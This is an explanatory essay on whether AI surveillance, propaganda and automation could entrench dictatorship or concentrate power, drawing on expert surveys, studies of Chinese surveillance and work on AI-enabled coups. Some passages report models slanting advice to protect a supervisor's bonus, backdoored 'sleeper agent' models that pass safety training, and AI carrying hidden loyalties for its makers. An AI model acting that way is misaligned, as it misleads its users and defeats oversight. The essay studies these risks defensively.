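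The experts estimated that, if governments and companies carry on as they are, false information has a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 and the centralisation of power an 18.0% chance. The list included deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared reality as separate risks. The experts gave each of these two, like the other 22, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions.

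In their written reasons, the experts described versions of all three lay scenarios. One imagined the largest AI companies gathering huge amounts of data and selling it to a government for surveillance. Another thought AI could "puppeteer the emotions and thoughts of vast swathes of a country". A third, writing about the loss of a shared reality, feared "the dissolution of the coordination mechanisms that prevent species-level catastrophes". This expert was describing an existential risk factor, because people who cannot agree on facts cannot cooperate to stop a pandemic or a war. Others were less alarmed. One argued that the public already believes so much nonsense from television and other sources that AI can do only limited additional harm.

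Experts could choose the top level on financial grounds alone, and some did, so the percentages are not forecasts of tyranny or the end of truth. One expert cited the cost of scams to justify a high rating for false information, and another supported a rating for the centralisation of power with the share of the US stock market held by its ten largest companies. The item on false information also covered only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's mistakes, and not propaganda.

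The threshold is low compared with an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced probability estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. They also concede that authoritarian lock-in might be as bad as 100 million deaths rather than one million, so their scale treats very unequal disasters as equal.

The choice of participants may also have raised the figures. They were specialists in AI risk, some of them volunteers, and each rated only the subjects they knew, which are presumably the ones that worry them most. But when all 272 chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included the centralisation of power, 22.1% disinformation and influence (which also covered surveillance and censorship) and 21.6% the loss of a shared reality. Only weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, ranked above all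 three. The specialists take these harms seriously, though most left each one out of their top three.

### What predictions of extinction leave out

In the fall of 2023, the typical AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In the voter poll that Jain described, 27% thought extinction likely. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a probability and the second is a share of people.

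Such estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between versions of the question. The estimates were much lower when researchers also gave the odds of other rare events. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most people who answer these surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis".

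The 2023 survey offers weak evidence that not many researchers were counting human tyranny as an additional risk when they estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. One group estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or disempowerment, and gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A second group considered only cases in which humans lose control of AI, and gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The first question covers every case in the second, plus any route through war or human tyranny, so its estimates should have been higher. But different people answered the two questions, and the second group may have given higher estimates because the phrase about losing control was more frightening.

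Experts' disagreements about catastrophic AI tend to be about control. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI and found two clusters of belief, one that sees future AI as a tool people can switch off if it misbehaves and another that sees it as an agent likely to develop a drive to preserve itself. Across the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said that such risks are generally overstated. None of the nine statements that participants rated dealt with surveillance, propaganda or the loss of truth. This gap matters because the belief that AI will remain an obedient tool is reassuring only about AI that acts on its own, and a dictator would want an obedient tool.

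Polls on extinction can also miss people who expect AI to bring about a permanent dictatorship. Most of its subjects would still be alive, so these people could truthfully say that AI will not cause extinction. The 2023 survey was more likely to count them because it included disempowerment as well as extinction, but a researcher might reasonably doubt that the human species has lost its power when some humans are still in charge.

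None of these studies measured how many people who expect an AI catastrophe have surveillance, propaganda or the loss of shared truth in mind, or how many people who fear those harms think society could never recover from them. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people who expect a catastrophe how they think it would happen, and people who fear those harms how long they think the damage would last.

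## Could AI surveillance make a dictatorship permanent?

AI surveillance probably couldn't make a dictatorship permanent by itself. AI can do much of the watching that used to take many secret police, and in China, police who bought facial recognition seem to have prevented some unrest with it. But dictators are overthrown by their own colleagues more often than by crowds. A regime can last for centuries only if its risk of collapse is tiny every year, so surveillance would have to protect it from palace coups, weak heirs and foreign enemies as well as from protesters.

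### The labour of watching

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 and at least 170,000 informers, in a country of 16 million people. That is roughly one employee for every 180 people, and the Stasi still couldn't follow everyone. In a country of 100 million, a secret police force would need about two million full-time staff to spend ten minutes a day on each person's messages and movements.

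Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that today's dictatorships seldom use human informers on the Stasi's scale. Informers damage trust between citizens and hold back the economy, and managing them requires a large bureaucracy whose members may turn on the dictator. Digital surveillance needs fewer people and is easier to hide.

Police have long relied on keyword searches, but these can't tell a call to protest from a news report about one, and they miss people who speak in hints. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take context into account and summarise months of conversation.

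Some people in China have been trying to use language models for surveillance and censorship. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 pieces of text, assembled to help a language model flag sensitive posts. The texts included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs. These cases are evidence of what officials or their contractors want to build, but not of how well it works.

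### False alarms

Suppose that 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are organising opposition, and that the police have a detector that flags 99% of the organisers and clears 99% of everyone else. The police get a list of 9,900 organisers and about a million innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people on it are organisers.

If a second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 9,800 organisers and 10,000 innocent people remain, so about half the people on the list are organisers. A third such check would leave about 9,700 organisers and only 100 innocent people.

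But the errors often won't be independent. If one program mistakes a shopkeeper's face for an activist's, the location of the shopkeeper's phone might clear them, but another program working from the same photograph may well make the same mistake. If the second check cleared only half of the innocent people, half a million would still be on the list.

Without AI, a police officer has to do the second check. At a week per person, checking a million people would occupy 20,000 officers for a year. A language model could read the same files at a small fraction of the cost, so AI may matter more for making the later checks affordable than for making the first one accurate.

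A real detector of dissent is unlikely to be 99% accurate. Engineers can measure the error rate of facial recognition because they know whose face is in each test photograph, but nobody has a reliable list of secret opponents to test against. Secret opponents also try to look like everyone else.

Dictators may not need that much accuracy, though. Even the first check in the example is 99 times as likely to flag an organiser as an innocent person, so organising remains very dangerous. But the government must still decide what to do with the million innocent people it also flags. Xu notes that indiscriminate repression can lower productivity, provoke a backlash and split the ruling elite, and that it deters protest less effectively than repression aimed at particular opponents.

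### What surveillance has done in China

In Xu's theory, surveillance saves a dictator money by identifying the serious opponents, whom the dictator can then arrest. Without that information, the dictator has to keep the whole population fairly content, with welfare and public services, so that moderate people won't join a revolt.

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that reached different parts of China at different times. By 2005, about 40 of some 320 prefectures had completed a system of population databases, internet monitoring tools and identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. Between 2008 and 2012, about 660 counties and city districts completed pilot networks of street cameras.

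Xu studied about 2,860 counties, comparing changes in those that had a completed system with changes in those that didn't. Where police had the databases, spending on police, prosecutors and courts was 3.6% to 11.6% higher than it would otherwise have been, depending on the statistical method. Where they had the cameras, the number of known political prisoners almost doubled relative to other counties. Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly in the counties with databases. The total shortfall in social spending was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so these counties weren't simply moving money from social programs to security.

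The doubling started from a low base of 0.13 recorded political prisoners a year in the average county. The cameras added about 0.1 per county, or some 60 people a year across all the pilot areas. The true numbers are probably higher, because the human rights groups that compiled the records cannot have learned of every case.

By 2017 the difference between the two groups of counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that local governments may already have arrested most dissidents, or that citizens may have learned to hide. Surveillance had succeeded if the first explanation is right, but had stopped working if the second is. Most of this surveillance relied on databases and ordinary cameras rather than AI.

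For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. They found that local police bought more of the technology in the three months after unrest.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so the places with the most AI may also have the most protests. To get round this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which the police can't control. On days when people are protesting somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether a protest also breaks out in a particular place. They checked whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where police already had more AI.

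A one-standard-deviation increase in past police purchases of AI, roughly the difference between an average police force and a well-equipped one, reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. The reduction was at least half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras without AI made no difference. There was also no clear effect when hospitals, banks and schools had bought the AI, which suggests that the reduction came from police use rather than local wealth or modern government.

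The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half. Officials with good surveillance might also be better at keeping protests out of the news. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, and censors are unlikely to treat all three alike.

Police forces that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the best evidence that AI replaces some of the labour of surveillance. The technology can also spread to other governments. Companies that won police contracts after unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later and became three times as likely to start exporting.

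Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. People still do some of the surveillance. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes the system as merging digital technology with grassroots organisations.

Xu's later work, which Rutgers (2022) summarises, compared digital surveillance with surveillance by people. Both discouraged political participation, but the digital kind was less intrusive, and Xu concludes that it can expand rapidly without much opposition. However, Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more obedient at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of breaking the rules.

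### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

Stable totalitarianism is total political control that lasts indefinitely because something has removed the usual causes of a regime's fall. Fewer protests alone would not meet this definition, because the regime could still fall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes stable totalitarianism as an existential risk, but does not apply that label to AI surveillance that only helps a government control hundreds of millions of people.

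In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how such a regime might arise. He focused on totalitarian rulers, who terrorise whole populations to try to turn normal, selfish people into willing servants, whereas ordinary dictators mostly want to stay in office. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, though Caplan thought they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to keep power.

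The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. In a 2005 Econlib summary of the chapter, Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

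Caplan (2010) thinks the main weakness of a dictatorship is succession. Founders like Stalin are ruthless, but their successors may believe in the system only half-heartedly. Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reform the Soviet Union, and it collapsed. Caplan thinks that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

Heirs and officials lose their commitment partly because they can see how people live elsewhere, and some defect. A regime could protect them from foreign influence by sealing the country off, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. As long as free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to choose between keeping up with them and keeping its future leaders loyal.

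Caplan therefore sees two great dangers: technology that solves the problem of succession, and political movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, though he admits that this involves guesswork.

### How small the yearly risk would have to be

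If a regime has the same chance of collapse every year, *p*, its chance of surviving for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Small differences in the yearly risk become enormous over time:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | 2% | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 2% | 50 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
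| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

Real dictatorships are near the top of this table. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* reports that the typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and nearly 25 years since then. Digital tools may have contributed to the increase, but so may other changes, such as the decline of military juntas, which tend to be unstable.

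Even a dictator who never grew old might not last for a thousand years. According to 80,000 Hours (2018), Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his programme to make himself immortal had succeeded. Stalin had been dead for 65 years by then, so this implies a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.34%. At that rate, he would have a 71% chance of ruling for a century but only a 3% chance of ruling for a millennium. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, disagreed with Caplan's estimate.

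The Chinese evidence suggests a much smaller drop in yearly risk than the one from 2% to 0.1%. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. If uprisings account for a tenth of a regime's 2% yearly risk of falling, and AI prevents a quarter of them, the risk drops to 1.95% and the chance of lasting a century rises from 13% to 14%.

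That calculation probably understates the effect. A coup often replaces the dictator but leaves the dictatorship in place, so uprisings may account for more of the risk to regimes than to individual leaders. But even if uprisings made up half of the risk to a regime, preventing a quarter of them would raise its chance of lasting a century only to 17%, and preventing all of them would raise it to 37%.

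A constant yearly risk is a simplification, since the risk usually rises when a leader dies or loses a war. Nobody knows the true figure for a regime with advanced AI, and this uncertainty makes very long survival more likely than the average risk would suggest. Someone who thinks yearly risks of 2% and 0.1% are equally likely should give the regime an 18% chance of lasting a thousand years, almost all of it from the possibility that the lower figure is right. Using the average risk of about 1% would put that chance close to zero. The possibility that AI would make a few regimes extremely stable may therefore matter more than its effect on a typical one.

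### Coups, heirs and foreign rivals

Surveillance may protect a ruler better against a coup than against a popular uprising. Few insiders are in a position to stage a coup, and a larger share of them than of the public may be plotting, so false alarms are less of a problem. If 100 of 10,000 senior officials are conspirators, the 99% accurate detector flags 99 conspirators and 99 loyal officials. A single check therefore produces a list of 198 people, half of them conspirators, and the police can investigate everyone on it. Xu adds that a regime that stops protests early depends less on soldiers to put them down, which reduces the risk of a military takeover.

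Whoever runs the surveillance becomes a threat to the rest of the leadership. After Stalin's death in 1953, his colleagues were so afraid of Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police, that they had him arrested and shot. AI reduces the number of people a ruler has to trust, but the few who control the system have more power than any Stasi officer had.

AI might also solve the problem of succession, because a ruler could leave behind a system that goes on enforcing the same policies and picks officials for their loyalty. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers this kind of lock-in possible but not particularly likely, since the regime would face serious technical problems as well as resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. One technical problem is that the founder would have to hand the regime's security to a machine and be confident that it would still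 follow the founder's wishes centuries later, in situations nobody had foreseen.

North Korea's Kim family has passed power from father to son twice without advanced AI, and the state has lasted since 1948. It has also accepted the disadvantage that Caplan describes, since it has sealed itself off and is far poorer than South Korea. Nuclear weapons make that disadvantage easier to bear, because a country that can deter an invasion doesn't need to keep up with its rivals. Writing about the Soviet Union on Econlib (2009), Caplan argued that with nuclear weapons and strict internal security, communism "could have lasted forever".

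Domestic surveillance does not stop a foreign army, so a regime without a nuclear deterrent would need some other way to hold off or defeat its rivals, perhaps a large lead in AI.

### Rulers misled by their own data

Surveillance might also make a regime more fragile by giving its rulers a false picture of the country. *Spirals of Delusion*, by Farrell, Newman and Wallace, argues that AI can reinforce an autocracy's ideology and fantasies at the expense of accuracy. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so AI learns from distorted data. Officials act on the results, and citizens respond by hiding more. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but people harmed by them can protest and seek redress. In a dictatorship, the errors may go unseen, especially by the rulers.

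This view can be reconciled with Xu's argument that surveillance solves the dictator's lack of information, if the two concern different kinds of knowledge. To arrest an organiser, the police need to know who met whom and where, and phones and cameras record that whether or not people are honest. To run an economy or judge whether a war would be popular, a ruler needs to know what people really think. Surveillance may improve the first kind of knowledge while making the second less reliable. Xu accepts that repression could make people hide their opinions more in the long run, and suggests that this gives governments a reason to keep repression out of sight.

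Advisers can mislead a ruler as badly as data can. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power more dangerous, so the dictator chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones. That leaves nobody who knows better in a position to prevent a mistake. AI could break this pattern if it told the ruler unwelcome truths, but the officials who choose and train the system have strong reasons to make it agreeable.

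It is less clear that bad decisions bring regimes down. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and the Communist Party stayed in power. Mistakes are more dangerous to a regime when they involve other countries. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost the war and were out of office the next year. Pol Pot's Cambodia attacked Vietnam, which invaded and overthrew him in 1979. If Farrell and colleagues are right, AI could make a dictatorship safer from its own people but more likely to start a war that destroys it. A world government would have no foreign enemy to lose to, so it could survive errors that would bring down an ordinary dictatorship.

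## How do experts think AI could concentrate power?

Experts on power concentration worry more about AI that carries out orders than about AI that watches people. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power has always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and those people could refuse to help. If AI did their jobs, a handful of people might take over a government without anyone else's support, or one company might become richer than most countries. Most of the experts' accounts include surveillance and propaganda, but as tools that help a small group rather than the source of its power. Experts disagree most about whether one group could get so far ahead in AI that its rivals couldn't stop it.

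### The people who can refuse

Svolik counted how authoritarian leaders lost power and found that insiders removed about six times as many as popular uprisings did. A ruler can't simply dismiss these insiders, because he needs people to command the troops, guard the palace and collect taxes. Democracies depend on such people too. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

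In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. To seize power, or to turn the state against the public, a leader needs many people to cooperate.
2. Those people can refuse, warn others or change sides, and a leader who expects this may not try.
3. AI may become able to do most of the work of soldiers, officials and engineers.
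4. Whoever trains and instructs the AI decides which orders it will refuse, if any.
5. A leader with enough obedient AI therefore needs very few human helpers, and the risk of refusal stops being a restraint.

A plot is harder to keep secret when more people are involved. If each member had a 1% chance of reporting it, a plot with 500 members would stay secret less than 1% of the time, while a plot with five members would stay secret 95% of the time. Real plotters choose people they trust, and nobody knows the true rate, but at any plausible rate a small plot is much more likely to stay secret than a large one.

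Hadshar, in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), notes that even without AI, a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene. AI would make less difference in countries where the rest of the army tends to stand aside than in established democracies, where coups almost never happen and a plotter would have to expect resistance from officers, judges and civil servants.

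### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

In the simplest route in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a head of state or a general openly replaces staff with AI that obeys them personally instead of the law. This could look like ordinary military discipline, since armies expect obedience. But most democracies also expect soldiers to refuse clearly illegal orders, and an AI system would do that only if its makers had built it to.

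There is a little evidence that AI models can favour a boss without anyone asking them to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models for advice on a fictional company's investments in 5,757 trials. They instructed each model to be objective and told it whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. They also gave every model a document showing that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached a target. In some trials the company was about to miss the target, and cutting an investment could save the bonus.

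Models that reported to the chief executive cut 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at risk than when it was safe. For models that reported to the auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. That difference could be due to chance, though a follow-up with four of the models makes loyalty a more likely explanation. Putting the bonus at risk raised the cuts by 12.2 points when it belonged to the model's own supervisor and by 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive.

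Only five of the eight models showed a clear effect in the main experiment, and those five were older or smaller. Slanting advice about a budget is also much less serious than helping to overthrow a government. Still, the result suggests that telling an AI system whom it works for can be enough to make its advice less impartial.

A second danger is that the people who build an AI system could give it a hidden loyalty. The system would behave normally in tests and daily use but favour its makers, or a foreign government, when it had the chance. If companies use each generation of AI to help build the next, the loyalty could carry over to later systems, eventually including ones that an army depends on. *AI Integrity* (2026) treats this as a security problem and lists hostile states, insiders, terrorists and AI systems themselves as possible culprits.

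In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Reacting to a cue is far easier than secretly serving someone's interests for months, so the experiment shows only that normal behaviour in tests is weak evidence of loyalty.

Exclusive access to AI could concentrate power even if no AI is disloyal. A few people in a company or government might control AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and could use it to gain influence step by step until nobody was able to oppose them. Hadshar points out that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. This is often sensible, because keeping a dangerous model private is safer, but it also means that outsiders may not know how large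 the company's advantage is.

### Wealth and a growing lead

Economic growth could also concentrate power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from the possibility that AI will take over much of scientific research, including research on AI itself. They estimate that AI's total intellectual labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade once the two are similar in size.

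Such growth would mostly benefit people who own property. Today someone without property can earn a wage, and an employer who treats workers badly may lose them. If machines do nearly all the work, most income goes to the owners of land, computers and factories, and everyone else loses wages as the usual way to catch up. Hadshar adds that governments would have less reason to look after their citizens if AI companies, rather than workers, paid most of the taxes.

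Countries and companies could also pull away from one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies that follow the same path of growth, one of them always a step ahead. The size of an economy at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *tⁿ*, where *e* is about 2.72. With a lead of one step, the larger economy is *e* raised to the power ((*t* + 1)ⁿ − *tⁿ*) times the size of the smaller. Everything then depends on *n*, which determines whether growth speeds up or slows down:

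| Steps since the start | Leader's relative size if growth speeds up (*n* = 2) | If growth is steady (*n* = 1) | If growth slows down (*n* = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 20 times | 2.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 148 times | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 1,097 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the case where growth speeds up. The follower never falls further behind in time, but a modest lead becomes overwhelming because so much happens in each step. If growth slows down instead, the follower almost catches up under the same formula. The model also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but companies copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and sometimes steal secrets, all of which would shorten the lead.

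A leader could try to make a temporary advantage permanent by buying up scarce minerals and the best sites for power stations, filing patents on a huge scale, building in places that no country owns, such as the high seas and outer space, or influencing the rules that others have to follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that a company at the front of an industrial boom might be able to build an automated army from scratch. That seems much less likely than buying land or filing patents, because governments watch for private armies and would have strong reasons to stop one early.

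Hadshar combines wealth, AI advice and government secrecy in an invented scenario. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI automates its own research, with Chinese competitors close behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Three years later, the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of most US computing power for AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would be disastrous, voters' AI assistants argue for the merger, and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex's executives could take control openly but don't need to.

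The executives in this scenario rule by controlling the advice that everyone else relies on, and nobody goes to prison for dissent. This is closer to the lay fear of propaganda than to the fear of a police state. For the scenario to happen, Apex's AI must be biased in its maker's favour, less advanced models must fail to detect the bias, and officials must keep relying on a supplier with an obvious interest in their decisions.

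Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published both *AI-Enabled Coups* and MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. Hadshar works there, and MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. These accounts agree on much, but they come from a small group of people who read one another's drafts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers working independently.

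### Lock-in

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside made a shorter version of this argument before Davidson and colleagues did. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), they wrote that AI could let a shrinking group control a whole population without needing millions of citizens to serve willingly as officials. Surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons might together allow that group to "lock in" its control, perhaps permanently. They wrote less than Davidson and colleagues about how someone would seize power and more about why it might be hard to take back.

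Some experts think AI could keep a regime going after its dictator dies. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime could save a copy of an AI system that had proved completely loyal and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, much as religions and states have preserved themselves through texts that people copy unchanged.

Hendrycks and colleagues also worried that AI could preserve the values of the time it was built. If people had built advanced AI in the 1960s, they would have trained it on moral views that many of their grandchildren reject. A society run by such a system might never have outgrown them. This could happen even under well-meaning rulers, whereas lay people who imagine a surveillance state nearly always imagine a cruel one.

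Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a government trying to protect the public could prepare the way for a totalitarian regime. If AI helped terrorists make biological weapons, the government could respond with intense surveillance and restrict powerful AI to a trusted few. The threat would be real and the first measures may be reasonable, whereas in the lay version a strongman uses disorder as a pretext for installing cameras.

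### Amodei's four tools

The expert account closest to the lay story comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would happen if one government owned it. He describes four tools with which that government could seize or extend its power:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Swarms of armed drones could defeat foreign armies and also follow every citizen at home.
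- **Surveillance.** AI could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
- **Propaganda.** An AI companion that knew someone for years could gradually shape all of that person's opinions.
- **Strategic advice.** AI could plan diplomacy, war and economic policy better than any human adviser.

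Surveillance and propaganda are the tools that worry the public. Amodei thinks a government's mass use of them against its own citizens is entirely illegitimate, but that democracies may need AI for weapons and strategic advice to defend themselves. The surveillance he describes would require far more capable AI than the Chinese police have used. Even with such AI, it would be hard to check whether people listed as silent opponents of the government had been wrongly flagged.

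Amodei also accepts the argument that AI could let rulers do without other people's cooperation. He writes that autocracies today need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's help.

He ranks the groups that might seize power by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it combines advanced AI with autocracy and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. Their laws and customs normally stop the army and the intelligence services from acting against citizens, but tools that need few operators could make those safeguards easier to evade. Autocracies that host large data centres come third, and AI companies fourth. Companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure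 of a state, but they have the best models, the most expertise and daily contact with millions of users.

Amodei has an interest in this ranking, because he wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. A commentary from the University of Illinois Chicago, *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, objects that he treats the commercial race as inevitable rather than as a choice made by leaders like him. These criticisms are reasons to be careful with his ranking and his remedies, but they don't refute the argument about human cooperation, which people with no AI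 to sell have also made. He also named AI companies as a threat, which did not serve his interests.

### What the lay surveillance story leaves out

Lay people and experts agree that the person who abuses AI is likely to be human, and they agree on two of the tools. But in the usual lay story, AI only does the watching, and human police still make the arrests. Travis M. came close to the experts' argument when he pointed out how many people surveillance used to require, but he was talking about its cost. Experts are more concerned with the conscience and self-interest of the people who carry it out. A secret policeman can still refuse to shoot if software only reads letters for him, but not if the government has replaced him altogether.

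The lay story also covers keeping power more than getting it. It typically begins with a regime that is already authoritarian, or with voters who elect a strongman. Davidson and colleagues explain how someone could take power in a country with working courts and elections, where surveillance alone would achieve little.

Some lay people fear technology companies' influence on government. Experts go further and imagine a company that takes over the government or becomes rich enough to ignore it.

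The lay story also leaves out speed. Facial recognition spreads from one police force to the next over years, which gives journalists, courts and voters time to react. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a single organisation might gain a decisive advantage within months. Someone watching for the lay story's warning signs, such as more cameras and arrests, might see nothing unusual.

### Would rivals prevent a monopoly?

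Several companies and at least two countries are competing to build the best AI. If their systems are similarly capable, one group's hackers face another's defenders, and people can check a false claim by one company's chatbot with another's. Zershaaneh Qureshi, interviewing Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, asked whether fears of extreme concentration of power depend on extreme assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself.

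Hadshar accepts that the feedback from AI research to better AI may be weak, in which case no developer could build a large and lasting lead. Better AI might also come from running models for longer rather than from very expensive training, which would let more companies compete. The column for slowing growth in the table above shows how the leader's advantage would then fade.

Amodei replies that only AI of comparable power can defend against powerful AI, so defence depends on the balance between rivals, which self-improvement could upset. He shows that a growing lead would be dangerous, but not that self-improvement will upset the balance. The size of the lead remains an empirical question.

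Competition among a few firms also offers limited protection. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections in 2025. Market share doesn't measure ability, and competition among three strong firms might well be enough to stop one of them from seizing power. It would help much less against a government that took control of all three, as in Hadshar's scenario.

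Rivalry between countries has a similar weakness, because it is a better safeguard against a world dictatorship than against a national one. Amodei suggests that the world could split into autocratic blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with none able to conquer the others. Each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own.

Nuclear weapons might likewise stop a country with superior AI from conquering the rest, but Amodei fears that AI could locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He also thinks that a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never reach a clear point where a nuclear threat made sense. He admits that all of this may be infeasible, and these scenarios depend on abilities that nobody has demonstrated.

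### Would institutions and slow adoption prevent it?

Almost everyone who has power now would lose it if a small group took over, so voters, judges, journalists, generals and most billionaires have reason to resist. They start from a strong position. Hadshar notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. A group that took over one government would also still be far from controlling the world.

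Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, for AI disasters in general, evidence for one step in a chain of events does not support the whole chain. People may hand important decisions to AI and still keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why each of these safeguards would fail.

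Hadshar argues that existing checks on power suit a world in which people have roughly similar abilities and human labour matters. Strikes lose their force when machines do the work. Elections every few years may be too slow if the balance of power changes in months. People might also fail to notice what was happening, because of secrecy or misleading AI advisers. The point about strikes seems the strongest, since it follows directly from automation. The point about misleading advisers depends on how persuasive AI can be and whether people would rely on a single source.

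Institutions could also use AI to strengthen the check that human refusal provides. Soldiers may obey an illegal order out of fear or because everyone else does. An AI system that reliably obeyed the law would not have those weaknesses, and Davidson and colleagues recommend building systems that refuse to help with a coup. But it is hard to ensure that the people in charge can't quietly change the rules later. Whoever controls an AI system may be able to replace it with an update, more quickly than they could retrain an army of conscripts.

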